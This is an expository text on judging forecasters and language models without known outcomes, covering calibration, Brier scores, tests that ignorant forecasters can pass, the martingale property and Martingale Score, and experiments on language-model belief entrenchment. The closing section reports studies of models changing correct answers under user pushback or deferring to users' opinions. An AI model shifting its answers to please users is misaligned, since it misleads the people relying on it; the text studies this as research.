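Calibration varies widely between fields. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) cites evidence that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated. Political and economic pundits did far worse in a study by Philip Tetlock, quoted in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011). Between 1985 and 2005, optimists gave probabilities of 65% to good ten-year outcomes that occurred 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad ones that occurred 12% of the time. Someone who gave 65% to every such good outcome would have a worse Brier score (0.38) than someone who always said 50% (0.25). Feedback may explain much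 of the difference between the fields, because weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, while the pundits had to wait a decade.

Language models also tend to be overconfident, and the training that makes them useful can make this worse. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4 was well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after the later training that shaped its answers. Ding's tests of 2025 models, described in the previous section, also suggest overconfidence if we treat the share of matching answers as a model's confidence. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question matched, the shared answer was right only about half the time.

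Even a perfect record can mislead if the new questions are a different mix. Suppose Ben said 15% on 40 winter days and 40 summer days, and it rained on 10 of the winter days and 2 of the summer days. He should have said 25% in winter and 5% in summer, but his errors canceled out over the year. Someone who relied on his record next winter would be caught in the rain more often than expected.

Dawid describes a forecaster who could pass a simple calibration check while missing an obvious pattern. After r wet days out of n, this forecaster puts the chance of rain the next day at (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains on half of all days, the forecasts settle near 50% and are calibrated. But if wet weather comes in spells, so that rain follows a wet day 80% of the time, the forecasts are far too low after every wet day. Dawid proposes checking calibration separately on the days that follow rain. A judge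 can likewise check the forecasts that most resemble the new question, although using fewer forecasts makes the result less precise.

The expert panels in the first section give another reason for caution. Cooke and colleagues measured "statistical accuracy", which is a form of calibration, and weighting experts partly by this measure did not improve statistical accuracy on the test questions.

### The score a forecaster expects

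A forecaster's own probabilities imply the Brier score they should expect. Someone who gives an event probability p expects a squared error of (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, which averages to p(1 − p). On the 100 days above, Ann expects 0.21, Ben 0.12 and Carla 0.038. Ann and Ben get the scores they expect, but Carla scores 0.13.

A judge can calculate the expected scores from the forecasts alone, without knowing the weather. A calibrated forecaster's expected score equals the actual one, so a judge who knows that Ann and Ben are calibrated can tell that Ben is more accurate. But a judge who only assumes that all three forecasters are calibrated will choose Carla, because the most confident forecaster always has the best expected score.

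*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay by a member of staff at the forecasting site Metaculus, proposes comparing the expected score with the actual one after the events. The comparison helps with a common difficulty, which is that a good Brier score may only reflect easy questions. Even an ideal forecaster could score 0.085 only on questions that were mostly quite predictable, with true probabilities around 91% or 9%. If the true probability of an event is t and the forecaster says p, the actual score exceeds the expected one on average by

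(t − p)(1 − 2p)

If the true probability is 0.8, a forecaster who says 0.95 can expect to score 0.135 worse than their forecast implies, and one who says 0.6 can expect to score 0.04 better. A large gap therefore shows overconfidence or underconfidence, but a gap of zero shows little, because a forecaster who answers 50% to everything expects a score of 0.25 and gets exactly that, whatever the true probabilities. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out underconfidence on others.

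In the essay's simulations, each with 1,000 questions, systematic overconfidence changed the expected score much more than the actual one. Random errors mainly worsened the actual score. Comparing the two scores therefore detects misplaced confidence better than it detects poor judgment.

### Correction by a better calibrated model

A second forecaster can sometimes show that the first is miscalibrated before any outcomes are known. Kong and colleagues use this to correct a strong model with a weaker but better calibrated one. In their example, both models estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The strong model estimates 10% for half of the investments (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B). The weaker model, called the reference, estimates 50% for all of them and is known to be calibrated.

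The strong model's forecasts average 40%, but if the reference is calibrated, half of the investments will double, so the strong model must be wrong somewhere. Kong and colleagues' method makes the smallest change that removes the conflict. Under the Brier score, that means raising both forecasts by 10 points, to 20% and 80%. This improves the Brier score by exactly 0.01, however the successes are divided between the groups. Suppose that 30% of group A and 70% of group B double. The strong model was right about group B, so the correction makes that forecast worse, but it improves the forecast for group A by more.

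This reasoning resembles the accuracy argument for coherence, in which moving to the nearest coherent credences guaranteed an improvement. A bookmaker could also exploit the difference by buying tickets from the strong model at an average price of 0.40 and selling them to the reference at 0.50, making an average of 0.10 per ticket whatever happened.

Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when no pattern of outcomes could make both models calibrated. If the strong model had forecast 20% for group A and 80% for group B, its average would match the reference, and the method would change nothing because it only detects conflicts between the two models. But those forecasts could still be the wrong way round. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B doubled, the strong model's Brier score would be 0.52.

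The guarantee also depends on how well calibrated the reference is. If only 40% of the investments went on to double, the strong model could have been perfectly calibrated, and the correction would worsen its score by 0.01. In this example, the correction helps only if more than 45% double. Kong and colleagues work out how the guarantee weakens as the reference becomes less well calibrated, but measuring the reference's calibration requires known outcomes. The method also needs enough unlabeled questions to estimate how often each pair of forecasts occurs together.

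The experiments used open-source language models before instruction training as references for correcting the same models after it. The corrections significantly reduced both the Brier score and the average gap between confidence and success, and were competitive with methods that use the correct answers. This is promising when both versions of a model are available, but a well-calibrated model could still be incoherent.

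### Coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Dawid proved that every coherent forecaster is confident in their own calibration, so this confidence is worthless as evidence.

The theorem concerns someone who forecasts one day at a time and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Any rule may be used to select a set of days, as long as it doesn't use a day's outcome to decide whether to include that day. The forecaster must be certain that the average forecast and the actual frequency on the selected days will converge as the number of those days grows without limit. Ordinary calibration is the case where the rule selects days with similar forecasts, such as those close to 30%.

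The proof starts from each day's error, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it does not. The forecast is the forecaster's own probability of rain given everything known so far, so the expected error is always zero and the errors behave like winnings in a series of fair bets. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the average error after n days will typically be no more than about 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. Dawid used a theorem about such sequences to prove that the average shrinks to zero with probability 1.

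Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day and gives the next day's maximum a 50% chance of exceeding it. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded the named temperature 80 times. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of at least 80 was less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that the forecasts were too low and start raising them. But each forecast was already supposed to account for all the earlier results, so Dawid argued that correcting them now would be incoherent. He thought a sensible forecaster should correct them anyway, and that this counted against coherence as a universal standard.

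In a published reply, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but not Dawid's conclusion. The theorem assumes that the forecaster has perfect memory and has decided in advance how to respond to every possible discovery, which no human could do. Real forecasters who change their methods may have noticed something they had failed to consider. Kadane also gave an example of how little coherence requires. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent, and by Dawid's theorem is certain of being calibrated.

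The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 to treating calibration as a goal. In the long run, all coherent forecasters expect to achieve it, so it gives them no reason to prefer one opinion to another. In the short run, it can reward them for hiding what they believe. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on nine days, two of them wet, and now thinks the tenth has an 80% chance of rain. Saying 80% gives an expected calibration error of about 0.021 over the ten days. Saying 30% reduces it to 0.002, because rain would make three wet days out of ten. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a forecaster judged by it expects to do best by saying 80%.

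### Calibration without knowledge

Forecasters can also become calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows how easy this is when the test only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency, even though every forecast after the first could be completely wrong.

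Real calibration is harder because the forecasts have to match the frequencies within each group. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still achieve this, whatever the weather does. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true".

Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker", who chooses each day's weather and remembers all past weather and forecasts.

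1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds in any random choices. The forecaster could then state the true chance of rain each day, rounded to one of a fixed list of numbers. With enough days, the frequencies would come close to the forecasts.
2. So for every strategy of the rainmaker, the forecaster has a reply that achieves good calibration.
3. In a finite game where both sides may choose at random, John von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the order to be reversed. If there is a good enough reply to every strategy, there is also a single random strategy that does as well on average against all of them.
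4. The forecaster can use that strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

Hart also showed that N³ days are enough to bring the expected gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N. So 1,000 days are enough for a gap of 10 percentage points, and 8,000 days are enough for a gap of 5 points.

The forecaster has to choose at random, and the rainmaker must not see the choice before setting the weather. Otherwise the rainmaker could send rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry whenever it was not. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but the guarantee covers every sequence, including those produced by an opponent who knows the forecaster's method.

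The theorem guarantees calibration but not resolution. Unlike Ann, this forecaster doesn't need to know the long-run frequency of rain, but neither of them can separate wet days from dry ones. Foster and Hart (2023) show how someone who knows nothing about weather can calibrate an expert's forecasts. Whenever Carla says 5%, a copyist states how often it rained on the earlier days when she said 5%. In the long run the copyist's forecasts settle at 90% and 15%, and score 0.12 to Carla's 0.13. The copyist still relies on Carla to sort the days.

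### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

A natural response is to look for a better test. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that a very wide class of tests has the same weakness. They consider a tester, Alice, and a forecaster, Bob, and make three assumptions:

- The test is unlikely to reject Bob if he knows the true probabilities.
- It uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts Bob actually made.
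- Bob knows how the test works.

An ignorant Bob can then pass any test Alice chooses with almost the same probability as an expert, however much data she collects. The proof uses another game against nature. If Bob knew the odds nature uses to choose outcomes, he could announce them and, by the first assumption, would probably pass. A version of the minimax theorem then gives him a random way of choosing forecasts that will probably pass no matter what nature does. The second assumption is needed for the theorem to apply.

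Alice can avoid this problem by asking for more than daily forecasts. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) requires Bob to hand over a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history, including those that never happen. The test uses a fixed list of sequences and rejects a theory if the outcomes keep coming extremely close to sequences on the list. "Close" is defined so strictly for each theory that a true theory would almost never fail. But the list is the same for every theory, so whatever random method Bob uses to choose one, there are sequences of outcomes on which he is certain to fail.

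A forecasting program can meet this demand more easily than a person, because a tester can run it on invented histories. The test still has limited practical use. The sequences that expose Bob may be very unlikely to occur, and for any finite list of ways nature might work, he can choose a theory that will almost certainly pass under all of them. A related test rejects ignorant forecasters in finite time, but Foster and Vohra note in their survey that this can take extremely long.

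Other ways around the problem relax different assumptions. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known efficient method can do on ordinary computers. The sequence of outcomes encodes a number followed by its factors, and the test fails anyone who did not expect the correct factors. Bob then fails because he lacks computing power, not because he is ignorant of the subject. Alice can also keep her choice of test secret, but this doesn't help if Bob knows the odds with which she will choose each test, because he can treat her choice as one combined test and prepare for that. She gains something if he has no idea how she will choose, because he cannot prepare for every possible test at once. She can also compare Bob with other forecasters, which a later section covers.

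Paying forecasters does not automatically solve the problem either. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes and examines whether informed forecasters would accept it while uninformed ones refuse. It confirms an earlier negative result for experts whose only advantage is already knowing which model is correct.

These theorems describe the worst case, in which a forecaster sets out to pass a known test. Most forecasters have no such strategy, and poor calibration over a long record, like that of Tetlock's pundits, is still good evidence that their probabilities should not be taken at face value. Good calibration is weaker evidence of knowledge. The Brier score is more demanding because it also rewards resolution, but it has no fixed pass mark. Ben's 0.12 shows that he forecast better than Ann, but not whether he forecast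 well, because the best achievable score depends on how predictable the rain was, which nobody knows in advance.

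## Whether beliefs change as the evidence warrants

A forecaster usually revises their probability estimates several times before the outcome is known. Some patterns of revision are faulty whatever the outcome, so a judge can look for them without waiting for it.

### Why the next change should be unpredictable

Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 used cars of a certain model have a faulty gearbox, so a buyer has a credence of 0.3 that a particular one does. A mechanic's quick test gives a warning for 400 of the 1,000 cars, and 240 of those 400 are faulty. After a warning, the buyer's credence should rise to 240/400 = 0.6. The other 600 cars include the remaining 60 faulty ones, so without a warning it should fall to 60/600 = 0.1. Before the test, the credence the buyer should expect to have afterwards is

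0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3

which is the credence the buyer has already. This is no accident of the figures. Someone at 0.3 who sees a 40% chance of rising to 0.6 must see a 60% chance of falling to 0.1, because no other number restores the average. For any claim H and any evidence E, the laws of probability give

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E) = P(H)

The *martingale property* requires a reasoner's expected future credence to equal their present one. The name comes from the theory of fair games, in which players expect to have as much money after the next bet as they have now. A reasoner may still know that their credence will change, and even that it is more likely to fall than rise, as long as the possible fall is proportionately smaller than the possible rise.

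Now suppose the buyer's credence in a fault is 0.3, but the buyer expects it to be 0.4 on average after the test. The buyer already thinks the evidence will, on balance, favor a fault, and so has no reason to wait for it before moving to 0.4. Anyone can see this mistake without opening the gearbox, because a bookmaker could buy tickets on a fault from the buyer at 0.30 today and sell them back after the test at an average of 0.40.

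The rule covers only changes that come from learning. People who expect a few drinks to make them confident that they can drive home safely should not adopt that confidence in advance.

Paleka and colleagues' "expected evidence" check, described earlier, applies the same equation at a single moment by asking a forecaster for all the credences in advance. Following credences over time can also catch people whose advance answers are consistent but who don't update as those answers implied when the news arrives.

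### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) built a test on this property that doesn't require knowing what evidence the reasoner saw. They measure *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in credence. They measure *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and falls to 0 at certainty. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, because people should change their minds only as much as they are learning.

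The car buyer's credence has a 40% chance of moving by 0.3 and a 60% chance of moving by 0.2, so the expected movement, measured in squared changes, is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Uncertainty starts at 0.21 and ends at 0.24 after a warning or 0.09 without one. Its expected final value is 0.15, so the expected reduction is also 0.06.

The general proof takes one line of algebra. If a credence changes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

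(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Given the present credence, the first factor on the right is fixed, and the second factor averages zero by the martingale property. The test therefore finds too much movement when credences above 0.5 tend to fall and those below 0.5 tend to rise, and too little when the reverse happens. Changes that start at exactly 0.5 always balance, so the test cannot find a fault in them.

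Augenblick and Rabin imagine Abigail, who is following an American presidential election. The table uses their figures for her credence that the Republicans will win, for a case in which the Republicans lose.

| Credence | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | | 0.228 |
| 0.54 | 0.036 | 0.248 |
| 0.78 | 0.058 | 0.172 |
| 0.44 | 0.116 | 0.246 |
| 0 | 0.194 | 0 |
| Total movement | 0.403 | |

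Her total movement is 0.403, against an expected 0.228. The excess alone doesn't show that she overreacts, because faultless reasoners often move more than expected. For example, someone waiting to see whether two tosses of a fair coin both land heads starts with a credence of 0.25. If the first toss lands tails, the credence drops to 0, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss lands heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75 as it should, but half of all paths have much more movement than that.

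Movement on a single path is suspicious in itself only when it is very large. Augenblick and Rabin proved that for a faultless reasoner who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer, total movement exceeds about 2.07 less than 5% of the time. Six swings between 0.2 and 0.8 would exceed that. Even a faultless reasoner may move very little. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe in the next 100 days, and has an even chance of avoiding one. Half the time, a careful observer's credence that he will win rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of less than 0.01, and total movement is about 0.003 instead of the expected 0.25.

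Judges therefore need many paths. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, one reasoner gave each piece of evidence 1.2 times its proper weight. The test detected this error 10% of the time with 10 paths and 62% of the time with 100.

### Forecasters, an algorithm and a market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 credences from 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Inaccurate reporting could inflate movement, but to explain the 20% excess, the typical error at a credence of 0.5 would have to be about 13 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin calculated the 20% by treating each outcome as the forecaster's final credence. Without the outcomes, the excess was 32%, so it could be detected before the outcomes were known.

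Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. An indicator of a person's reasoning must be stable in this way to be useful, but stability alone does not show that it is related to accuracy.

The baseball website Fangraphs had the opposite fault. Its algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, and over 11,753 games its estimates moved 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much across 286,257 sporting events, a figure Augenblick and Rabin calculated after removing rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

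Beliefs can move too much when people neglect base rates or overreact to new evidence, and too little when they underreact or show confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people tend to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, so these errors could cancel out and leave the right amount of movement on average. To address this, the paper proposes comparing excess movement at different times before the answer is revealed, using the time left as a guide to how strong the evidence is.

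Like calibration, the martingale property does not require a reasoner to know much, so some bad reasoners pass the test. A dogmatist who never changes a credence passes, with no movement and no reduction in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin note that people who ignore some of the evidence also pass, because their credences match those of a faultless reasoner who never saw it. Someone who tosses a coin every morning and raises or lowers a credence by 0.05 depending on the result passes too, unless the credences are checked against outcomes.

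### The Martingale Score

Language models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and their credences can change along the way. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured whether a model's starting point predicts these changes. Over many questions, they fitted the straight line

change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant

and called the slope M the *Martingale Score*. If the martingale property holds, M should be about zero. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. With a score of 0.1, a claim at 0.8 gains 0.06 more on average than a claim at 0.2. He and colleagues interpret positive scores as *belief entrenchment*, a systematic tendency to update in favor of what one already thinks, regardless of the evidence. The slope cannot detect every predictable change, because a model that raised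 all its credences by 0.1 would score zero.

They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4 in three domains. The first was forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The second was opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views. In the third, the models read the abstracts and reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and decided which to accept. Each model worked under three conditions: with no special instruction, told to consider that it might be wrong, and told to argue only for its existing belief.

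The score was positive in 51 of the 54 settings in which a model reasoned step by step, and in 48 of those it was larger than chance would explain. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Each score measures a single step, so the effect can build up over a long chain. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions instead, no score differed reliably from zero.

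The three exceptions fit poorly with He and colleagues' interpretation. All three were in paper review, under the instruction to argue only for the existing belief. That instruction should produce the most entrenchment, yet DeepSeek V3 scored −0.149 under it.

The way He and colleagues measured credences also complicates the interpretation. They had GPT-4o read each chain and write down a probability after every step, and they instructed it to give its own assessment as an independent observer. The score therefore partly measures how far one-sided reasoning persuades a reader. Three other models gave similar ratings, with correlations to GPT-4o's between 0.75 and 0.78, as did two people who each rated about 20 problems, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.88.

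In forecasting, settings with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line, a model with a Martingale Score of zero did slightly better than guessing, and a model at 0.04 did worse than guessing. The comparison therefore includes many forecasters with no apparent skill. Paleka and colleagues left such forecasters out of their own study to avoid exaggerating the link.

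He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show a link between the score and accuracy in paper review. They suggest that conferences' decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers, which is plausible, since committees often disagree about the same paper. But they also recommend the score for open-ended questions like those on Reddit, which have no correct answers. The evidence for that use comes only from forecasting. Paper review, the other domain where they could check accuracy, resembles open-ended questions more closely because it depends more on judgment.

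### Entrenchment or a timid first answer

Good thinking can also produce a positive score. Suppose a reasoner starts with a credence of 0.4 on half of its questions and 0.6 on the other half, then moves to 0.2 and 0.8 after thinking them over. The slope is 2, because the starting credences differ by 0.2 and the changes, -0.2 and +0.2, differ by 0.4. The table shows two ways the answers might turn out.

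| | Share true in each half | Martingale Score | Brier score before thinking | Brier score after thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid at first | 20% and 80% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Entrenched | 40% and 60% | 2 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Both reasoners break the martingale property, since anyone who had noticed the pattern could predict every change in their beliefs. The first started too close to 0.5 and corrected this by thinking, while the second started in the right place and became overconfident as it thought. Only the outcomes can distinguish the two cases. If the first reasoner had not thought at all, it would have had a perfect Martingale Score of zero but made worse forecasts.

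He and colleagues' results show signs of both. The link with worse Brier scores suggests entrenchment, but on average the models' reasoning moved their credences slightly towards the truth, which entrenchment alone would not do.

### Right on average

The martingale property concerns what reasoners expect, but the tests average over what actually happened. These averages match the reasoners' expectations only if the reasoners are right, on average, about the evidence they will see. Dawid's theorem showed the same gap between expecting to be calibrated and being calibrated.

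The Martingale Score becomes a test of calibration if we take the outcome itself as the final credence. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.9 to claims of which 70% are true and 0.1 to claims of which 30% are true. When the answers arrive, credences in the first group fall by 0.2 on average and those in the second rise by 0.2, for a score of −0.5. The forecaster appears to overreact to news, but moving to certainty is the only correct response to learning the answer, and the score is negative because the original credences were too extreme. A single surprise, such as a pandemic, can also move credences on hundreds of related questions in the same direction.

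Augenblick and Rabin's test is less sensitive to some wrong starting points. In their simulations with 100 paths, it flagged a reasoner who started at 0.6 instead of 0.5 only 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate they allowed. They suggest this could be an advantage for researchers who want to detect bad reasoning rather than bad starting points.

In *Misspecified Bayesianism*, Molavi (2025) shows how much depends on assuming that people are right about what evidence to expect. Without that assumption, a change of belief is possible for people who apply Bayes' rule perfectly whenever their initial credences are a mixture of the average credences they end up with and some other set of credences. When there are finitely many possibilities and people start with some credence in each, this condition rules out almost nothing.

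For example, suppose that 100 analysts each give a different company a 0.3 chance of being taken over, and a month later their credences average 0.75. Every one has risen, which looks like a gross violation of the martingale property. But each analyst may have expected a 40% chance of news that would justify 0.75 and a 60% chance of news that would rule out a takeover:

0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.3

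The bad news never came. The analysts were wrong about the world, but they may have updated perfectly on what they saw. Molavi concludes that testing whether people follow Bayes' rule may not be feasible in many environments. He et al. cite Molavi's earlier work for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. But the property holds only relative to the reasoner's own expectations, which their score does not measure.

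When forecasters' credences always rise, anyone trying to correct them has good reason to care a great deal whether they misuse evidence or keep expecting the wrong evidence. The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whom to trust, because such forecasters are unreliable either way.

A judge can avoid part of the problem by asking reasoners what evidence they expect. In 2025, Sohaib Imran and colleagues proposed the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, which compares a language model's changes of credence with the model's own estimates of how likely the evidence was. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. The car buyer starts with odds of 3 to 7 on a fault. A warning is 3.5 times as likely from a faulty car (240 of 300) as from a sound one (160 of 700), so the odds should become 10.5 to 7, a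 credence of 0.6. The coefficient is the correlation, over many pieces of evidence, between the changes the model makes and the changes Bayes' rule requires given the model's own likelihoods, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

Imran and colleagues tested models trained only to predict text and found higher coefficients in the larger and more capable ones. Unlike with the tests based on the martingale property, a model cannot raise its coefficient by ignoring evidence. But a correlation does not depend on scale, so a model that always changed its beliefs half as much as it should would still score a perfect 1.

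### Errors in reading the first belief

Suppose a reasoner never changes its mind, but a judge misreads each of its credences by a small random amount. When the judge reads the first credence too high, the second reading will usually be lower, so the reasoner seems to have backed down. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, point out that this pushes the Martingale Score below zero. For a reasoner who satisfies the martingale property, the measured slope will be about

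−(variance of the errors) / (variance of the true credences + variance of the errors)

If the true credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have one of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2. Errors also inflate Augenblick and Rabin's measure of movement, because every misreading adds spurious changes. Both tests can therefore make a faultless reasoner appear to overreact.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by relating each change to the reading before the one the change starts from, because that earlier reading's error does not affect the measured change. On a simulated perfect reasoner, this moved the score from −0.035 to 0.002. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. Under the same assumption, errors in the readings cannot explain He and colleagues' positive scores, because such errors would have lowered them.

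Akke and colleagues then studied five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as they searched for the best protein, catalyst or chemical recipe. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a batch of experiments and received the results from existing data. A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated its credence that each ingredient belonged to the best combination. Even after the correction, all five models overreacted. Their slopes were negative and their credences moved too much, with the first change about three times as large as later ones.

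A model that updated perfectly could still appear to overreact if it started with overconfident hunches about chemistry. To test for this, Akke and colleagues replaced the ingredients' names in some runs with unrelated words such as "Lamborghini" and "birch". The models still overreacted, so these hunches cannot be the whole explanation.

These results point in the opposite direction from those of He and colleagues, who studied models thinking without new information, whereas these models received new data every round. A model could become entrenched in the first situation and overreact in the second, so a judge should not treat a score from one task as a measure of a general trait. Akke and colleagues add that satisfying the martingale property is neither necessary nor sufficient for searching well.

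### Thinking without new evidence

Bayes' rule describes how to respond to new evidence, but a reasoner who is only thinking gets no new evidence. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion from the available evidence, so further thought would change nothing. Other reasoners change their credences by thinking, and it is less clear that these changes should satisfy the martingale property, which requires a reasoner's current credence to equal the average credence they expect to have later.

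There is a good argument that people should not be able to foresee which way thinking will move their beliefs. If they know from experience that thinking usually takes them from a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, they could start at 0.8. A large change can still be unpredictable. Someone asked whether 17 × 24 is more than 400 might start at 0.5 and reach 1 after working out that it is 408, but before doing the multiplication they could not tell whether their probability would rise or fall.

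But they have to learn this about themselves first, and a model's opening sentence may come too early to use any such lesson. Logical induction, described earlier, is a suitably modest standard because it allows temporary predictable drift. By that standard, a positive Martingale Score on a few hundred questions shows room for improvement but does not show that the reasoner is irrational.

Repeating a question is a simpler case, because a reasoner's own answers add no evidence about the world. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small language models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each model seeing its earlier answers. They read the probability of each option directly from the model, which avoids the errors of a judge. For Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five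 answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that a run of past answers gives the model information about its own uncertainty. The drift largely disappeared when they began the run with five answers the model had given separately.

Settled credences are not necessarily better. Llama answered 78% of the common-sense questions correctly when Kim and colleagues asked each one once, but only 50% when they took its answer from a long run of repetitions. They also trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. The trained model had better Brier scores than the original on all three sets of questions when five separate answers were supplied at the start, but worse scores on two of the three when only one was supplied.

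## Resistance to manipulation and irrelevant influence

A reasoner gets no new evidence about the world when someone repeats or rewords a question, flatters the reasoner, or insists without a reason that its answer is wrong. If its judgment changes in response, an evaluator can object without knowing the right answer. But a reasoner could pass every test of this kind by never changing its mind, so the criterion must also require its judgments to change in response to what is relevant to the question.

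A test of whether a reasoner resists irrelevant influence should be paired with a test of whether it responds to relevant evidence. Suppose three doctors each diagnose 100 patients. Relatives with no medical knowledge question every diagnosis, and a laboratory then reports results that ought to change 40 of them. The first doctor changes nothing either time. The second changes 50 diagnoses to please the relatives and all 40 after the laboratory's report. The third changes 2 for the relatives and 38 for the laboratory. The third doctor is plainly the best, but would rank second on either test alone, behind the first doctor at resisting the relatives and behind the second at responding to the laboratory.

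Irrelevant influences also cause problems described in earlier sections. A stray remark can make a model's credences less coherent, and a bookmaker can exploit anyone whose price for a bet depends on how it is worded.

### Designs that work without the answers

The simplest design changes one cue and leaves everything else alone:

1. Choose a question and a cue that should make no difference, such as the order of the options or the asker's opinion.
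2. Write two versions of the question that differ only in that cue.
3. Give each version to one of two groups formed at random, or to a language model in separate sessions.
4. Compare the answers.

If 70% of one large group says yes and 40% of the other does, at least about 30% of people would have answered differently had they seen the other version. The share may be larger, since a cue can push some people towards yes and others towards no.

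Language models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, so a tester also needs to know how often that happens. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) took a model's answer to a question, added one line of pushback from the user and asked for the answer again. They then repeated the conversation without that line. If a model changes its answer 30% of the time with the line and 20% without it, the pushback accounts for 10 percentage points.

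In another design, researchers give two groups the same argument but attribute it to a different source for each. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small language models notes containing evidence against their wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 61% of its wrong answers when the note was presented as a reference, but 54% when the user presented the same words as a personal opinion. The other three models also corrected fewer answers when the note came from the user.

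A tester can also present equally strong arguments on opposite sides and see whether their effects cancel. Someone with a credence of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1. An argument that doubles the odds raises the credence to 0.75, and an equally strong opposing argument halves the odds and lowers it to 0.43. Hearing both should leave the person at 0.6. Someone who instead moves to 0.75 after the favorable argument but only to 0.55 after the opposing one will end up at 0.71 after hearing both, if each argument changes the odds by the same factor as it did alone. The tester has to compare odds because even the correct changes are unequal when measured in probabilities, up by 0.15 and down by 0.17.

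A tester can't easily be sure that two arguments are equally strong, but can roughly match their strength by describing the same study to everyone and reversing its result for half of the readers. Even then, a reader who already knew about the favorable result should change their view only if shown the unfavorable one.

Swapping the answers that two sources support helps separate the influence of each source from the plausibility of its answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) had a user support one wrong answer and an outside source support another, then repeated the question with the two answers swapped. The models that changed their answers usually sided with whichever source the question presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin.

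### When a cue is evidence

All these designs depend on the tester's view of what is relevant, which can be wrong. For example, a tester might treat a source's identity as irrelevant even though the reasoner knows the source's track record. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that the answer to a question is yes, and a source that is right 90% of the time answers no. If the source's mistakes are unrelated to the person's own evidence, Bayes' rule changes the odds of yes from 7:3 to 7:27, a credence of about 0.21. The same answer from a source that is right half the time should leave the credence at 0.7. A tester who counted any difference between the person's responses to the two sources as a fault would penalize good reasoning.

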